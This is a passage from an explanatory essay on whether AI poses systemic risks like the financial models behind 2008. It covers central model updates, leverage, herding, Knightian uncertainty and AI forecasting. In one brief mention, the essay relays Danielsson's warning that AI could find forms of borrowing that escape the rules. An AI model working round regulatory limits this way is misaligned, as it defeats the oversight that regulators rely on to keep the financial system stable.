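An attack might also disable the backstop. If hackers shut down a payment system, a central bank's money may not reach the banks that need it. Danielsson points out that the same attack can be a costly nuisance on a calm day and a disaster during a crisis, when officials are already busy and people may take a late payment as a sign that a bank is failing. A record of handling such attacks on calm days is therefore poor evidence of safety in a crisis.

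Many AI errors, such as a bad first draft, need no backstop because they are small or easy to reverse. The comparison with financial models understates the risk of AI where its errors cause lasting harm that no institution exists to contain.

### One change for every copy

When credit models went wrong in 2020, each bank had to repair its own. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change the model for all its users at once.

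Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 firms. If each firm repairs its own model, taking 60 days on average, the firms are exposed for a total of 60,000 days. If a single provider corrects every copy after two days, the total falls to 2,000. Now suppose the provider later releases a faulty update and takes two days to reverse it, which adds another 2,000 days. The total is still far lower, but the faulty update affects all 1,000 firms on the same two days, so none of them can take over another's work.

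The provider could reduce this risk by sending each update to 1% of firms first. A fault that appeared quickly would then affect only ten firms. But a fault that appears only in a crisis would go unnoticed in the trial and reach every firm.

Frequent updates also make testing harder. A bank that tests a model in March may be using a different version in April. The bank can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and keeping the version it tested. But then the developer cannot correct the bank's copy. Open-weight models also do not solve the problem of shared errors, because developers train them on much the same data as the leading closed models, as Danielsson notes.

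Central correction also depends on someone recognising the error. Danielsson worries that financial supervisors will use the same few models as the firms they supervise. If a model fails to detect a danger, the firms and the supervisor will all miss it, and they may take their agreement as evidence that there is no danger. So this difference makes AI safer against known flaws with a clear remedy, but less safe against flaws in an update or errors that nobody recognises.

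### Leverage and incentives

Bad models alone did not cause the 2008 crisis. As with the hedge funds of August 2007, the harm from a model's error depended on how much a firm had borrowed. If a model fails to predict a 5% loss on $100 billion of mortgage securities, a bank that put in $10 billion of its own money survives, but one that put in only $3 billion is insolvent.

The damage in 2008 is therefore a poor guide to how much damage AI errors will do. An AI error matters far more when a heavily indebted fund or a power grid depends on the answer than when nobody has much to lose, so AI could be either safer or less safe than the comparison suggests.

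AI used in finance becomes part of the same system of debts. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to study how AI would affect that system's stability. It finds that AI amplifies the system's existing weaknesses, namely leverage, shortages of cash and opacity, partly because AI processes information well and acts fast. If selling first is the best response to a shock, better AI systems will sell sooner. They can therefore make a crisis worse without making an error, much as accurate risk models can lead firms to sell together. Danielsson also warns that AI could find forms of borrowing that do not count as borrowing under the rules.

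Incentives work differently on AI. Traders kept using a formula they distrusted because their bonuses depended on it, and rating agencies earned fees from the securities they rated. An AI model receives no bonus, but the threats of losing one or going to jail do not deter it either. The firm that uses it still seeks profits and can instruct it to pursue them. A regulator can punish the firm, but the firm has to control its AI, and Danielsson says nobody yet knows how to give AI suitable incentives.

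### Whether AI will cope better than people

Danielsson argues that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, when it is needed most. Almost all financial data come from ordinary days, every crisis is different in detail, and nobody knows how banks and governments will react to extreme stress. Meanwhile, people will come to trust AI because it performs well in normal times.

Crises may have more in common than this suggests. Danielsson himself says in *AI and Systemic Risk* (2024) that they share the same fundamentals, so a model could learn to look for warning signs such as heavy borrowing. His 2026 slides give reasons to doubt this would be enough. The dangers take years to build up, governments are unwilling to act on them, and new ones emerge where supervisors are not looking. He concludes that AI has "no inherent advantages" in preventing crises, even with access to all the literature and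 data.

People also have little experience of crises. If a typical rich country has one every 43 years, most bankers will see only about one at home during their careers. Danielsson's argument gives good reason to expect AI to be unreliable in a crisis, but not necessarily worse than people. He prefers people mainly because they differ more from one another, so they are less likely to all sell at once. In the Federal Reserve's herding experiment, language models followed the crowd less often than finance professionals did, but it did not test whether the models made the same errors as one another.

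*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument, which draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. The paper uses Knight's idea of uncertainty for "unknown unknowns", possibilities that nobody has thought of. It argues that machine learning neglects these because its standard methods assume that the world will stay as it was in training. Developers try to anticipate problems and train a model on them, but nothing in this process directly rewards coping with a problem nobody anticipated.

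Developers train AI models on the problems they anticipate, whereas evolution keeps producing different kinds of organism, some of which unforeseen conditions eliminate. Zebra mussels from Europe reached North America's Great Lakes in the 1980s and thrived there, although they had evolved elsewhere. Training hard on anticipated problems may even make a model more fragile, because the model learns to depend on its developers' assumptions.

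Lehman and colleagues give the subprime crisis as an example of people relying too heavily on a faulty model of risk. The crisis is a poor example of an unknown unknown, because analysts had described a fall in house prices and assigned it a low probability. The mass payment holidays of 2020 are a better example.

Lehman and colleagues also consider whether language models might avoid the problem. These models were trained on text about Knight's distinction and about how people reason when they are unsure, which could in principle help. The paper leaves the question open but doubts that reasoning alone is enough, because a model can reason carefully from a false assumption. Its evidence that language models are fragile is now old, and includes visual puzzles that it acknowledged had stumped the models only "until recently". The broader claim is hard to test because test designers can only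 include events they have foreseen.

AI safety researchers have looked to econometrics, the statistics of economic data, for ways to handle distribution shift. If only the inputs change, a modeller can reweight past cases to match the present. The hypothetical lender from earlier had 800 light users of credit, of whom 40 defaulted, and 200 heavy users, of whom 60 defaulted. If the next 1,000 borrowers include 500 of each, each past light user counts as 500 ÷ 800 = 0.625 borrowers and each past heavy user as 500 ÷ 200 = 2.5. The predicted number of defaults is 40 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5 = 175, which is correct.

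Other econometric methods make fewer assumptions. For example, a modeller can estimate how defaults rise with borrowing without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, as long as they average zero at every level of borrowing. But each method requires something to stay the same. Reweighting past cases to match current conditions fails if the link between inputs and outcomes changes, or if the past contains no similar cases, as with the mass payment holidays of 2020.

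The case for optimism is that capable models can do things people cannot. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) suggests that language models trained to forecast could absorb far more information than people, revise their predictions faster and perhaps think of possibilities that people miss. Thinking of those possibilities would matter most in an unprecedented event, because a firm can prepare only for what somebody has imagined. AI forecasters already roughly match the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, although most of its questions are not about crises.

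People are also sometimes easy to outperform. Professional forecasters underestimated inflation in 2021 by about three percentage points on average. Bank staff who remember past crises gradually retire, but developers can always include the 1970s in a language model's training data. In early 2021, an AI adviser would have been useful even if it had only reminded forecasters of that decade.

In 2020, banks needed to predict how much a policy would change what people did. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested language models on this skill by giving them plans that researchers had written before carrying out their studies and asking them to forecast the results. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers first shared in 2026. More capable models seemed to forecast better, though the newest were tested on fewer papers because their training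 data ended later. A model with this skill might have helped a bank estimate how many borrowers would keep paying once they received government aid. But researchers usually measure such effects by comparing people affected by a policy with similar people who are not, and a national lockdown leaves almost nobody unaffected.
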